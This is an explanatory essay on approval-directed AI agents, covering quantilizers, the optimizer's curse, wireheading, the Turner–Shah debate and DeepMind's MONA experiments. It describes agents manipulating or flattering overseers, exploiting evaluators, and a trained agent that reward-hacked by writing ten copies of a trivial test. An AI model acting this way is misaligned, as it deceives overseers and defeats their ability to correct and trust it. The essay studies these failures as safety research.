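In the first three rows, the change hardly affected the model's judgment. For an approval-directed agent, the mistakes about the beard and the mosquito would be harmless, since the agent would only refuse to do something acceptable. The mistake about the debts is worse, because the model strongly approves of putting creditors before hungry children. In the last row, the model did respond to the change. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model, and the researchers chose sentences that were likely to cause mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that a high correlation on familiar cases doesn't guarantee good predictions on unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't show how often newer models make such mistakes.

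Models also do worse when people disagree. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 verdicts from other users. They rewrote the dilemmas so that the models wouldn't recognise them, and asked each model for as many verdicts as there were human ones. For each dilemma, they calculated

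Δ = | share of people who found the behaviour acceptable − share of the model's verdicts that did |

The best single models had an average gap (Δ) of 0.25, and a panel of several models reached 0.22. Models matched people well when at least 90% of the human verdicts agreed. When people were almost evenly split, the average gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models, as if a model answered "acceptable" 84% of the time when only half the people did. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) found a similar pattern in decisions about who should receive a transplant. The models' decisions were close to people's in clear cases but far from them in contested ones.

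This matters for Shah's advice to ask when unsure. An AI most needs to ask about contested cases, but the models often settled on a single answer to them. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same tendency in studies based on the Moral Machine, a large experiment on dilemmas for self-driving cars. Larger models agreed with the average human preference, but their answers barely varied, while people's preferences were more graded. How researchers prompt the models may be part of the problem. Russo and colleagues improved the match by 64.3% when they included values that people tend to mention for each kind of dilemma in the prompts.

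A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, used a story about a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They compared five models from 2024 and 2025 with two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742. In the smaller group's version of the story, the models' average ratings of the doctor's character in the four situations correlated with people's at 0.90 or higher.

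Despite that figure, people and models differed greatly in some ways. People rated a doctor who reported the fraud 1.23 points higher on a six-point scale than one who stayed silent. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, had a correlation of 0.92 but gave almost the same rating to staying silent (4.09) and going to the newspaper (4.08). An agent guided by those ratings would have almost no reason to prefer one to the other. People didn't think a doctor who reported the fraud was any keener to help others, but every model did. People also thought less of a doctor who seemed to want to harm a colleague, while in four of the five models this suspicion made less difference. The ratings can't show how people or models reached their verdicts. But if the models give less weight to hostile motives, they could agree with people about a typical whistleblower and disagree about a spiteful one.

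More capable models won't necessarily agree more with people on such questions. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of US adults and found that the larger and more capable ones differed more from the human average. But that study measured the models' own moral judgments, and a model can disagree with Hugh and still predict what he will say, just as a political analyst can predict the votes of people she disagrees with. Arthur needs to predict one particular person, so most of these studies measure something slightly different from what he needs.

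*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) comes closer. It describes a system trained to predict whether a given user would let an AI agent access particular data. With no record of the user's earlier choices, its predictions were right 66.9% of the time, and between one and four examples improved the accuracy by 10.8%. When the system was highly confident, it was right 94.4% of the time, so an agent could act alone on the confident predictions and ask the user about the rest. It would still be wrong in about one of every 18 cases it decided alone, or about five times a day if it made 90 such decisions. The user might never learn of these mistakes, because the agent would not have asked about them.

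## Can good proposals come from imitating people?

The search argument assumes an AI that picks its plans at random. An AI that has learned from records of human behaviour can instead propose the kinds of plans a person might try and leave Hugh to choose among them. If one imitated plan in 100 is good, Hugh has to judge about 100 plans on average to find a good one, rather than the billion in the ten-step example. Judging 100 plans takes him an hour and 40 minutes. He has a 63% chance of seeing a good plan among the first 100 and a 95% chance among the first 300.

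The imitation doesn't have to be very accurate. A proposer that stays on course at each of the ten steps only about 13% of the time will succeed about once in a billion tries. An imitator that manages 63% produces a good plan about once in 100 tries, because 0.63¹⁰ is about 0.01. Errors compound, so over 20 steps this imitator would succeed only about once in 10,000 tries.

Imitation also helps with criteria nobody thought to test for. In the example with 20 criteria, only one in 256 of the random plans that passed the written tests also met the eight criteria the tests left out. If human-like plans meet each of those eight 95% of the time, about two-thirds of the human-like plans that pass will meet all eight.

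### Drafts from a language model

A pretrained language model is an imitator of this kind. Pretraining adjusts it to predict each next word, or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. To write something, it calculates a probability for every possible next word, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. After "I'm sorry I missed your", it gives "call" a high probability and "carburettor" a very low one. It can therefore answer Hugh's awkward email without searching through 10⁸⁰⁰ possible replies, and it will usually write a different reply each time.

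Approval can then select among the drafts:

1. The language model writes several replies, say 20.
2. The approval model predicts how Hugh would rate each one.
3. The system sends the reply with the highest predicted rating.

Suppose one draft in 20 is excellent. A set of 20 drafts then has a 64% chance of containing at least one excellent draft, and the system will send it if the approval model ranks it first. The language model doesn't need to know anything about Hugh. If most people would apologise but Hugh would rather make a joke, a few of the drafts will probably contain jokes, and those can get higher ratings.

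### Taylor's quantilizer

Drawing more drafts gives the winner a higher rating, but it also makes unusual actions more likely to win. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to limit this risk in 2015, when she worked at MIRI. Her design, the quantilizer, works as follows:

1. Start with a base distribution, such as a list of actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them.
2. Rank the actions by a score. Taylor uses expected utility, but a predicted approval rating could take its place.
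3. Keep the highest-scoring actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution's probability.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to its original probability.

If *q* is 1, the quantilizer imitates people. As *q* approaches zero, it behaves more like a maximizer restricted to things people might do.

Now let *c*(*a*) be any harm from action *a* that the score fails to count, where *c*(*a*) is never negative. The quantilizer throws away all but a fraction *q* of the probability, and scales up what remains by 1/*q*. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before, which gives Taylor's bound:

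Expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the base distribution

Suppose one in 10,000 of the plans people would make for some job causes £1 million of damage that the score doesn't measure. Imitating people has an expected cost of £100 a plan. With *q* = 0.1, the worst case is that all the damaging plans rank in the top tenth, where they make up one plan in 1,000. The expected cost is then £1,000 a plan, ten times as much. If a damaging plan had the highest score, a maximizer would choose it every time, at a cost of £1 million.

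The bound holds even if nobody knows which plans are damaging. Armstrong argued that an AI needs human values to recognise dangerous effects, but a quantilizer can avoid most of them without recognising them, as long as people rarely cause them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an AI told to cure cancer, which could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. Even if this plan scores well, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it because people hardly ever would. For the same reason, it is unlikely to hand the job to a maximizer, even though that might be an easy way to get a good enough score.

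Choosing the best of ten drafts has the same limit on expected harm as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. A draft can only be chosen if the model writes it, and that is at most ten times as likely with ten drafts as with one. But the quantilizer's choice ranks in the top 5% on average, while the best of ten ranks in about the top 9% and misses the top tenth 35% of the time. A commenter on *Explained Simply*, a short introduction to quantilizers, recommends the best-of-several method as simpler and nearly as good. Another commenter notes that training on human ratings usually includes a related safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

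### When the bound gives little protection

The bound guarantees little if the base distribution is often harmful. If people cause a certain harm one time in five, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could cause it every time. A language model also imitates what people write, which isn't always what they do. One commenter on *Explained Simply* points out that the training text includes a lot of fiction, which makes the model less accurate about how people act. For example, murder is far more common in novels than in ordinary life.

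Repeated choices are a more serious problem. Suppose a trader makes a risky bet on one day in ten, independently each day, and ten such bets in a row would crash the market. The chance that the trader makes all ten is one in ten billion. A quantilizer that chooses afresh each day with *q* = 0.1 could make the bet every day, because the bet may fill the whole top tenth of that day's options. Ten days of this would crash the market, even though each choice obeys the bound. If the quantilizer instead chose a ten-day plan all at once, the chance of a crash would be at most one in a billion, but it would need an imitator that could propose good ten-day plans.

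A reader of the introduction worried that a superintelligence might fill the list with thousands of trivial variations on one dangerous action. Someone answered that the candidates come from a learned model of people, and the system that ranks them can't add any. This restriction protects the quantilizer as long as no part of the imitator is optimizing to influence the result.

### Does an imitator of planners become a planner?

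People act for reasons, so an imitator in an unfamiliar situation may have to work out what someone with those reasons would do. It could get the reasons wrong and still plan competently, so Taylor's warning about competent plans for the wrong goal applies to imitators too.

In 2008, Yudkowsky made a more alarming argument, which Cohen and Hutter restate and answer in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. To predict well what a person would do, part of an imitator may have to decide what to pay attention to, and those decisions serve the goal of an accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control of the world's resources, so that part would first try to gain control over humanity.

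Their general answer is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few people who did would accept human extinction. An imitator that took over and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person. An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so they expect anyone who predicts this outcome to justify every step with great care.

They think Yudkowsky's argument fails at the step from wanting an accurate prediction to seeking control. Making one prediction is a short-term goal, for which outside resources may be little use. And the part that directs attention only has data on how its choices affect the calculation it belongs to. These data fit the theory that its choices affect nothing else. They also fit the theory that its choices can affect the outside world through the computer's hardware, but that theory needs an extra account of how this happens,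 which no observations support. A learner that prefers simple explanations will therefore favour the first theory. The imitator may have a detailed model of the outside world, which it needs to predict people, without ever treating its own calculations as a way to change that world.

This argument is plausible for a system that only predicts, though it relies on an informal judgment of which theory is simpler. It is harder to apply to a system that also learns from what happens after it acts, because such a system gets evidence that its choices affect the world. Cohen and Hutter also defend imitation only against the charge that it would cause extinction. Their defense doesn't rule out lesser harms, such as theft by a perfect imitation of a dishonest accountant.

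As an imitator improves, it gets better at behaving like the person it imitates, whereas a person who becomes more capable gets better at achieving their own aims. This makes imitation safer, but it may also make it less useful.

### Can selection get past the human level?

An AI that imitates Hugh and keeps the best of 100 attempts can perform as well every day as Hugh does on his best day in 100. An imitator trained on many people can also combine knowledge that no one person has. In the comments on *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes, who is otherwise sceptical of imitation, imagines a person who has read two billion lines of code, which would take 100 years of reading day and night. He thinks this person could do programming tasks that take most experts eight hours, just by recombining what they already knew.

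But drawing more samples becomes impractical when a good plan needs several unlikely ideas. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol astonished professional players. Suppose a human would play a move like that one time in 10,000. An AI could find it by drawing about 10,000 human-like moves, if it could recognise the good one. A plan that needed ten such moves would turn up once in 10⁴⁰ tries. If the AI could recognise each good move as it came up, it would need only about 100,000 draws. So what an imitator can achieve depends heavily on the judge, as it did when Hugh approved one step at a time.

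Imitation may also be an inefficient way to reach even the human level. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider an AI that imitates an engineer designing a new type of jet engine. They suspect that it would need a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and that building one might be much harder than training an AI to do the engineering directly. The quality of the imitation also depends on how it is tested. One method discussed in the paper trains a second system to distinguish the AI's answers from a human's, and trains the AI to fool it. If the second system can judge grammar but not content, the AI will learn to write grammatical answers that may be wrong.

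### Imitating someone who is still learning

Byrnes argues that a fixed imitator can't reproduce years of learning, which affects where new ideas could come from. His example is a program from 2013 that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error. Suppose an imitator watches this program go from random play to expert play over a million rounds of practice, and the designers then stop the imitator's own learning. Byrnes argues that the imitator couldn't continue the process it had watched. With unlimited computing power, an imitator could consider every possible program and find the learning program, but no real imitator can search that widely.

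A commenter offered a counterexample, *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which a network imitates the record of another program's learning and then handles new tasks. Byrnes proposed cutting off the record before the teacher finished improving, to see whether the imitator would do better than anything it had been shown. The commenter pointed to a graph in which the imitator overtook its teacher, but later agreed that the imitator had probably seen the teacher's better performances too. Someone who watches a friend take 20 attempts to beat a video game may well need only two, but they have learned the friend's solution rather than how to find one.

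Another commenter attributed the limit to the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, rather than to imitation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of learning steps in one pass, however much text it receives. A different design might be able to imitate a longer process. Byrnes expects someone to build a system that keeps learning, though not by imitation.

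This doesn't matter for Hugh's email, because people have been writing such replies for centuries, but it does for research that depends on concepts nobody has yet. If Byrnes is right, good imitated plans for such research may be so rare that even a perfect judge would never see one.

### What trial and error adds

Training by trial and error can find actions that imitation would miss. The Atari program improved without any expert examples, and so did AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. Both had a reliable score that the game produced automatically. Their success shows that a learner can go beyond human examples when it has an external signal that distinguishes better actions from worse ones.

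The evidence from language models is harder to interpret, because most of them now combine imitation with further training. A commenter on Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* noted that GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. This counts against a strict human limit. But the further training may only have made a rare good idea more common, in which case the original imitator could have found the same solution with enough attempts.

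In a comment on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, another reader cited a new system that seemed to make mathematical progress in a similar way to humans. Byrnes replied that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics for a long time without one. He also said that language models had solved impressive problems but hadn't yet come up with useful new ways of thinking about mathematics. The reader thought that AI research, at least, might need few new concepts, because the existing ones still leave plenty of easy improvements to find. They could both be right, since Byrnes was talking about mathematics and the reader about AI research.

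### Where the knowledge of values comes from

An AI without a model of Hugh's goals can avoid proposing near-random plans by imitating people. The language model that drafts his email has no such model, yet many of its drafts are sensible. The charge of redundancy is also weaker when a system imitates people in general rather than Hugh alone, because it can offer him drafts he would never have written.

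But it doesn't refute the point that something has to steer the search. In the ten-step example, the training data supply about 23 of the 30 bits needed to find a good plan. People wrote those emails and plans with their own aims, and left out things they would have found pointless or appalling. The imitator reproduces the result without anyone having to list the reasons. It also reproduces people's prejudices and bad habits, and has less to draw on in situations without precedent.

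With imitation, most of the knowledge of human values comes from the training data. This improves on writing the values down, because the data already exist for a huge range of ordinary tasks. Hugh's approval has to supply only the last seven bits or so, including whatever distinguishes his wishes from other people's.

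## Does a search for approval find actions that only look good?

Picking the highest-rated of 20 drafts works well if the approval model ranks them correctly. But the model will overrate some drafts and underrate others, and an overrated draft is more likely to come first. Choosing by predicted approval therefore favors actions the model overrates as well as good ones. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

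### The best of 1,000

Suppose each action has a true value to Hugh, *v*, and the approval model gives it the rating

*r* = *v* + *e*

where *e* is the error. For simplicity, let ratings be any number instead of running from 0 to 1. Let *v* and *e* be independent standard normals, meaning that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The variances of independent quantities add, so the ratings have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal averages 3.24, so the highest of 1,000 ratings averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6. Since value and error vary by the same amount, each accounts for half of a high rating on average. The expected true value and expected error of Arthur's choice are both 2.3.

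The search is still worthwhile. A random action has an expected value of 0, and a perfect judge would get 3.24 on average. The model's errors average 0 across all 1,000 actions but 2.3 for the action it chooses. Someone who tested the model on random actions would therefore find it unbiased, then be disappointed by nearly every action it chose.

Larger errors make this worse. These are the averages for the best of 1,000 when the errors have different standard deviations:

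| Standard deviation of the errors | Winner's rating | Winner's true value | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 5.8 |

As the model gets worse, the winning action looks better and is worth less.

With normally distributed errors, a longer search still helps. When the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the best-rated of a million actions has an expected true value of about 3.4. This changes if the errors have heavier tails, meaning that enormous errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. Under a Cauchy distribution, for example, half the errors are smaller than 1 in either direction, but about one in 300 is an overestimate of more than 100. If Arthur chooses between two actions, the better-rated one has an expected true value of 0.24. If he chooses among 1,000, the winner almost certainly won because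 of a huge error, and its expected true value is below 0.01.

Hugh rates actions from 0 to 1, so no error can exceed 1, but many bad actions could get the same top scores as good ones. Learned models do make large isolated mistakes, such as GPT-4o-mini's strong approval of paying creditors before feeding one's children.

Arthur can partly protect himself by discounting ratings he has reason to doubt. Suppose a familiar plan has a rating of 3 and a strange plan has a rating of 5, with errors whose standard deviations are 0.5 and 2. Dividing each rating by 1 plus the variance of its error gives an expected value of 2.4 for the familiar plan and 1 for the strange one, so Arthur should choose the familiar plan. But he has to know which ratings are unreliable, and he won't know to discount the strange plan's rating if his model is confidently wrong about it. A quantilizer doesn't need that knowledge,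 because it stays close to what people usually do.

### A description that persuades Hugh

Even a perfect approval model would reproduce Hugh's mistakes. One commenter on Christiano's essay imagined a computer of unlimited power and a scan of Hugh accurate to the atom. For every action Arthur could take, a simulated copy of Hugh reads a detailed description and turns a dial to show how much he approves. Arthur then takes the action with the highest approval. The commenter expected this procedure to find a sequence of actions that would brainwash Hugh into approving.

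The danger comes from the number of possible descriptions. If one in a billion would lead Hugh to give a worthless plan full marks, he could easily go his whole life without meeting one. But the ten-step example has about ten trillion possible plans, and at that rate about 10,000 of their descriptions would mislead him.

Christiano replied that Arthur will find such a sequence only if he searches over sequences and Hugh judges each as a whole. If Hugh judges one action at a time, he reads only 200 descriptions, and the chance that any of them fools him is about one in five million.

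This protection depends on there being few possible actions. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who criticizes such designs, agrees that the problem should be mild in that case. But if an action can be something like three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart approval-directed agent to find actions that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Christiano also pointed out that the sequence does its damage when Hugh reads about it, not when Arthur carries it out. The winning plan might be to wave a robot arm in a pattern whose description Hugh finds irresistible. The failure is therefore more like the near-random proposals in the original objection than a plot against Hugh. A powerful system could still do harm by carrying out a plan that nobody had properly judged.

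He next suggested keeping Hugh smarter than the process that generates the actions, which is the purpose of iterated amplification. He conceded that a long enough search will find actions Hugh misjudges, even if a dumb process generates them. Suppose Hugh's AI helpers make him 1,000 times harder to fool, so that only one description in a trillion fools him. A search through ten trillion plans would still find about ten that do, so Hugh has to improve faster than the search grows.

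Another commenter worried more about Hugh's power to approve a change of overseer, because a manipulator would have to persuade him only once to hand over control. The commenter suggested adding a prominent warning against changing the overseer, or requiring an outside observer to agree, but noted that someone could manipulate several observers too.

Christiano considered what would happen if Hugh accidentally specified the wrong overseer. If that overseer were rational, it would approve of actions that looked reasonable to Hugh, since otherwise Hugh would notice the bug and fix it. Christiano didn't think this was a serious problem, because a failed attempt to specify Hugh would probably fail harmlessly rather than specify another mind as intelligent as Hugh.

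### Approval for internal steps

Christiano also hoped that approving each step of a search, as in the chess example, would protect Hugh from his own mistakes. An agent that only maximizes Hugh's rating might find and take an action that he overrates because he doesn't understand it. An agent with internal approval-direction also chooses its calculations by what Hugh would think of them.

Suppose Arthur is deciding how to spend the next second of planning. He could compare two suppliers' prices, or test which phrases make Hugh less critical. Hugh would give the test a very low rating, so Arthur doesn't run it and never learns the phrases. Christiano argues that a trick might earn Hugh's approval, but not for reasons that Hugh approves of.

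One commenter couldn't see how this would avoid Hugh's errors instead of moving them down a level. The criticism is partly right, because a harmful step doesn't always look suspicious. "Write a million proposals and keep the one with the highest predicted rating" sounds diligent, but it amplifies errors, and Hugh would have to know about the optimizer's curse to mark it down. Moving the errors can still help when a step is meant to fool Hugh, because it is easier for him to reject an attempt to deceive him than to see through the finished deception.

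Christiano later said that internal approval isn't really relevant to "prosaic AGI", meaning general AI built with roughly today's methods. One likely reason is that training adjusts a whole network according to its results, so nobody chooses its internal steps one by one.

### Is this still maximization?

Arthur still picks the action with the highest rating, so some readers doubted that he had avoided goal-direction. A defender of the idea argued that following a predictor at each moment differs from maximizing a signal, which may lead an agent to pursue subgoals. The defender also thought that an approval-directed agent's prediction errors would almost certainly not turn it against people.

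Suppose Arthur can spend today either working or flattering Hugh. Hugh would rate the flattery 0.2 lower than the work, but the flattery would put him in a good mood and raise his ratings by 0.01 on each of the next 100 days. An agent that maximizes its total approval over time will flatter him, because it loses 0.2 today and gains 1 later. Arthur compares only today's ratings, so he works.

Approval-direction therefore removes one reason to scheme, which is to earn better ratings in the future. It doesn't remove the optimizer's curse, because picking the top-rated of 1,000 actions favors overrated ones even if the agent ignores the future. The protection is also weaker when a single action can have lasting effects. If Arthur can start a program today that will run for years, one overrated choice could cause harm for just as long.

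### Judging plans with today's Hugh

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* distinguishes an easy problem of "wireheading" from a hard one. An agent wireheads when it gets a high score by corrupting whatever produces the score. The easy problem arises when an agent tries to maximize the reward it predicts it will receive. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a point whenever a counter ticks has a reason to tamper with the counter.

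The solution is to have the robot judge possible futures with its current scoring program, instead of by what it predicts the counter will show. If the program measures how tidy the rooms are, a future with a jammed counter and dirty rooms scores badly, so the robot gains nothing by tampering with the counter.

The hard problem is measuring how much Hugh likes a plan. If the program goes by how pleased he will be, it will give a high score to a plan in which the robot drugs him into delight. Demski presents approval-directed agents as a way around this, because they seek human approval of individual actions instead of planning to maximize overall approval. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes describes the remedy as letting the current human evaluate plans. Today's Hugh would reject the plan to drug him, even though his drugged future self might be delighted.

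Under Christiano's rule, Arthur maximizes E[ V(*a*) ], the expected rating Hugh would give action *a*. An agent that exploited Hugh would maximize E[ V(*a*) | *a* ], the rating it expects from him once it has done *a*. Drugging Hugh scores close to 0 by the first formula and close to 1 by the second.

The distinction is harder to maintain when Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters afterwards. Christiano says Arthur will make no effort to manipulate these ratings, but adds that Arthur's predictions depend on what he expects himself to do. If Arthur somehow came to expect that he would drug Hugh, he would also expect Hugh to approve of it afterwards. That expected approval could then lead Arthur to drug Hugh, making his prediction true.

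Consulting today's Hugh also does nothing to protect him while he is judging, because a description that brainwashes its reader would work on him too. Besides the difficulty of competing with systems that plan ahead, Demski asks how anyone can trust the learned model of the human. Demski has also noticed that people in this research write patch after patch until a change of perspective makes them all unnecessary, and then start writing new patches at a higher level.

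Demski illustrates the difficulty with learned models using an AI that learns from labelled examples what "building a bridge" means. The AI might conclude that the phrase means "a situation that people labelled as building a bridge". This theory will always fit the labels at least as well as the correct one. The designers can't refute it with a counterexample, because they would have to label the same situation both as building a bridge and as not building one.

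A commenter on Demski's post suggested that such an AI could learn the category of things that cause a person to include them among the examples, and then create stimuli that would hack that person's brain. An approval model could make a similar mistake by learning what leads Hugh to enter a high number instead of what he would endorse. Demski suggests asking people about invented cases where the two theories give different answers, including imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. But the AI would have to explain its theories in terms people could understand.

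### Pride in one's honesty

Byrnes thinks people already do something like consulting today's Hugh. His example is a man who takes pride in his honesty because he greatly admires Hugh, who prizes it. The man would love to have Hugh's approval, and he could get it by tricking the real Hugh into thinking he is honest. But the Hugh he imagines while deciding knows about the trick and is appalled by it, so the plan feels bad and he drops it.

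Byrnes attributes this to a hypothetical innate drive he calls "Approval Reward". When the man thinks of himself as honest, he gets an immediate burst of pleasure. Byrnes sees this as evidence that an approval-directed design is compatible with powerful general intelligence, and suggests that an AI might take a similar pride in honesty, loyalty and obedience.

The example shows that a mind can work this way, but not that it does so reliably. Byrnes says the man might still trick Hugh if other considerations outweighed his pride. The man's pride also depends on his beliefs about what Hugh values, and those beliefs may be wrong. In an AI, a learned substitute would take the place of the imagined Hugh. Byrnes doesn't know how to handle cases where the substitute's output differs from the real person's judgment, or whether the analogy leads to a safe design.

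In the comments, Byrnes pointed out that the admired person may be dead or a cartoon character, and so can't supervise anyone. A commenter then asked how such approval could stay tied to reality, since there seems to be no feedback to correct it if it diverges from what is actually good. The commenter also couldn't think of anyone working in philosophy or long-term strategy who was mainly motivated by the approval of fictional or historical figures. People in those fields seemed to want the approval of real people.

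Byrnes replied that he had no plan for making AI safe and was studying how human motivation works, much as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds without building a plane that looked like a bird. He didn't care much about what people usually do. If a few people sometimes keep to a virtue when they are sure nobody will ever find out, brains can do this, and he can try to learn how. His reply defends the analogy as a subject for research, but it doesn't supply the missing feedback.

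Arthur can get some feedback because the real Hugh is alive and can correct the model that stands in for him. In the thousand-action example, errors average zero over all the actions but 2.3 for the winners, which suggests that Hugh will learn more by checking the actions Arthur is about to take than by checking a random sample. He can then correct the model's mistakes about him, but not the mistakes that he and the model share.

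Another commenter suggested that an AI might care about the wrong group's approval. Many copies of an AI could come to seek each other's approval instead of people's, and their values could drift. Each copy might then be scrupulously honest by standards that no human had set.

### Turner's two children

In 2022, Turner argued that nobody should build an agent whose aim is to get a high score from an evaluator. He includes approval-directed agents that can choose from a wide range of actions. His objection doesn't depend on the agent tampering with anything physical, so it still applies if the evaluator is a prediction of what Hugh would say.

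He imagines a mother who wants her son to take school seriously. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing what she would judge to be hard work and good behaviour. At first, the boy does his homework in either case.

The boy who cares about her judgments builds a model of her. He notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and that the model scores plans slightly higher when they keep him near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time in the gym. As he gets much smarter, he finds that if he scribbles certain runes on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees to the left, the model returns a score of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to look for such a trick.

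Turner doesn't think the mother could solve this with a slightly better evaluation. He compares two people who are fanatical about diamonds, one preferring pink stones and the other white. He expects that both would make diamonds if they became superintelligent, but that an AI that wanted high evaluations of its diamond-making would not. He is about 95% confident that nobody will train an evaluator secure against an agent of equal intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the evaluator is reasonably smarter. The second estimate directly challenges Christiano's hope of keeping the overseer ahead of the agent.

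Turner objects to making a high evaluation the purpose of a search for plans. He has no objection to someone who thinks of a few plans, decides which feels best and carries it out. He says he considers at most three in most of his own planning sessions.

### Replies to Turner

Rohin Shah's main reply was that training a child to have the right values can also go slightly wrong. The mother might get a boy who values challenging, hard work, so he enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, people might mistake pictures of diamonds for real diamonds and reward an AI for producing them, and the AI would then value the pictures.

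Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, because an agent doesn't look for errors in its own values the way it looks for errors in an evaluator. Shah agreed that they don't have to be perfect, but thought a wrong value could be just as disastrous. If people had rewarded an AI for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, it might one day fill the universe with quartz.

He also thought an evaluator could be good enough despite its flaws, provided the agent couldn't exploit them. The evaluator could examine the finished plan, the reasoning behind it, and the agent's entire training history. It could also refuse to let the agent become much more intelligent unless the evaluator improved too. These measures would make Hugh harder to fool but would also give him far more to read.

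Turner and Shah disagreed about which agents the criticism covered. Turner had sketched a program that values diamonds. It suggests changes to its plan and keeps those it predicts will lead to more diamonds. Shah saw no difference between this and maximizing an evaluator's output. Turner said he was still somewhat confused about the exact definition, but that the difference lay partly in where the suggestions came from. A program that had learned by making diamonds would suggest ways to make diamonds, while one that had learned by pleasing an evaluator would suggest ways to study the evaluator. Shah replied that the argument should then be about how to train each agent, which Turner's comparison had left out.

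By that standard, an approval-directed agent built on an imitator of ordinary people should be safer than one that has practised for years at raising its ratings. Shah made a related point about Turner's habit of considering only three plans. A short list isn't safe in itself, because its safety depends on what produced the plans.

Wei Dai doubted that a limited search would be enough. People consider few plans and don't set out to fool themselves, but they still invent cults and destructive ideologies. He asked whether an AI that did as much thinking as a whole society would stumble on dangerous ideas at least as often. Turner agreed that people sometimes fall for such ideas, but maintained that a search that deliberately maximizes an evaluation would find far worse ones.

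Dai also mentioned that charitable funders receive many proposals written to impress them, yet nobody concludes that their work is doomed, and that funders respond by trying to make their evaluations harder to fool. Turner replied that funders do this because they cannot avoid such applicants, but that anyone designing a charitable system from scratch would be foolish to include agents whose only aim was to impress the funders.

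Another participant asked how Turner's alternative would work when people don't know what they want. They may want an AI to do some scientific work and nothing else, or to help them reach better philosophical views. The participant thought an agent acting on its own values was a poor fit for such jobs, and would choose an agent guided by an evaluator if those were the only options. The mother in Turner's story can choose between her two sons because she knows she wants a boy who works hard and behaves well. Christiano proposed using approval for people who can't say what they want that clearly.

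## What have tests of approval-trained systems shown?

Turner and Shah were arguing about imagined agents, but in January 2025 Shah and his colleagues at the AI company Google DeepMind published experiments on real ones. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method with a similar aim to Christiano's and cites his 2014 essay. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Training rewards the agent only for its current step, and an overseer supplies the foresight by rating how useful that step looks for the rest of the task.

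### The training objective

Suppose an agent in situation *s* takes action *a*. Let *r*(*s*, *a*) be the reward it gets immediately, and *f*(*s*, *a*) the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves its prospects. The two methods train the agent to maximize different totals:

Ordinary reinforcement learning: *r*(*s*, *a*) + E[ sum of all later rewards ]

MONA: *r*(*s*, *a*) + *f*(*s*, *a*)

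Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it. If an early step helps the agent gain reward by cheating later, training reinforces that step too. MONA does not credit the early step with the later reward. The overseer must also rate the step without seeing what it leads to, because otherwise the later rewards would influence the rating.

MONA targets what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend, through at least two steps that work only in combination. It doesn't help when the agent takes just one bad action that the overseer overrates, and a search for approval amplifies that kind of error.

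### Three opportunities to cheat

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for accuracy but not for how much of the problem they covered. The accuracy score counted a tenth as much as the score for passing the tests.

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent earns a reward of 0.09 for choosing ten varied tests and another 0.7 when its program passes seven of them. It might also earn 0.09 for choosing ten copies of one trivial test, and another 1 when a trivial program passes them all. Ordinary training reinforces the choice of trivial tests because their total reward is higher (1.09 rather than 0.79). Under MONA, only the 0.09 counts toward the choice of tests, so the agent has no incentive to prefer the trivial ones.

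After about 500 rounds of training, the ordinary agent was cheating in this way. On a list-sorting problem, it submitted the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

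The second experiment used invented loan applications. The agent summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that the correct answer was always "accept" for Welsh applicants and "reject" for English ones. Deciding by the applicant's cash flow was correct only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

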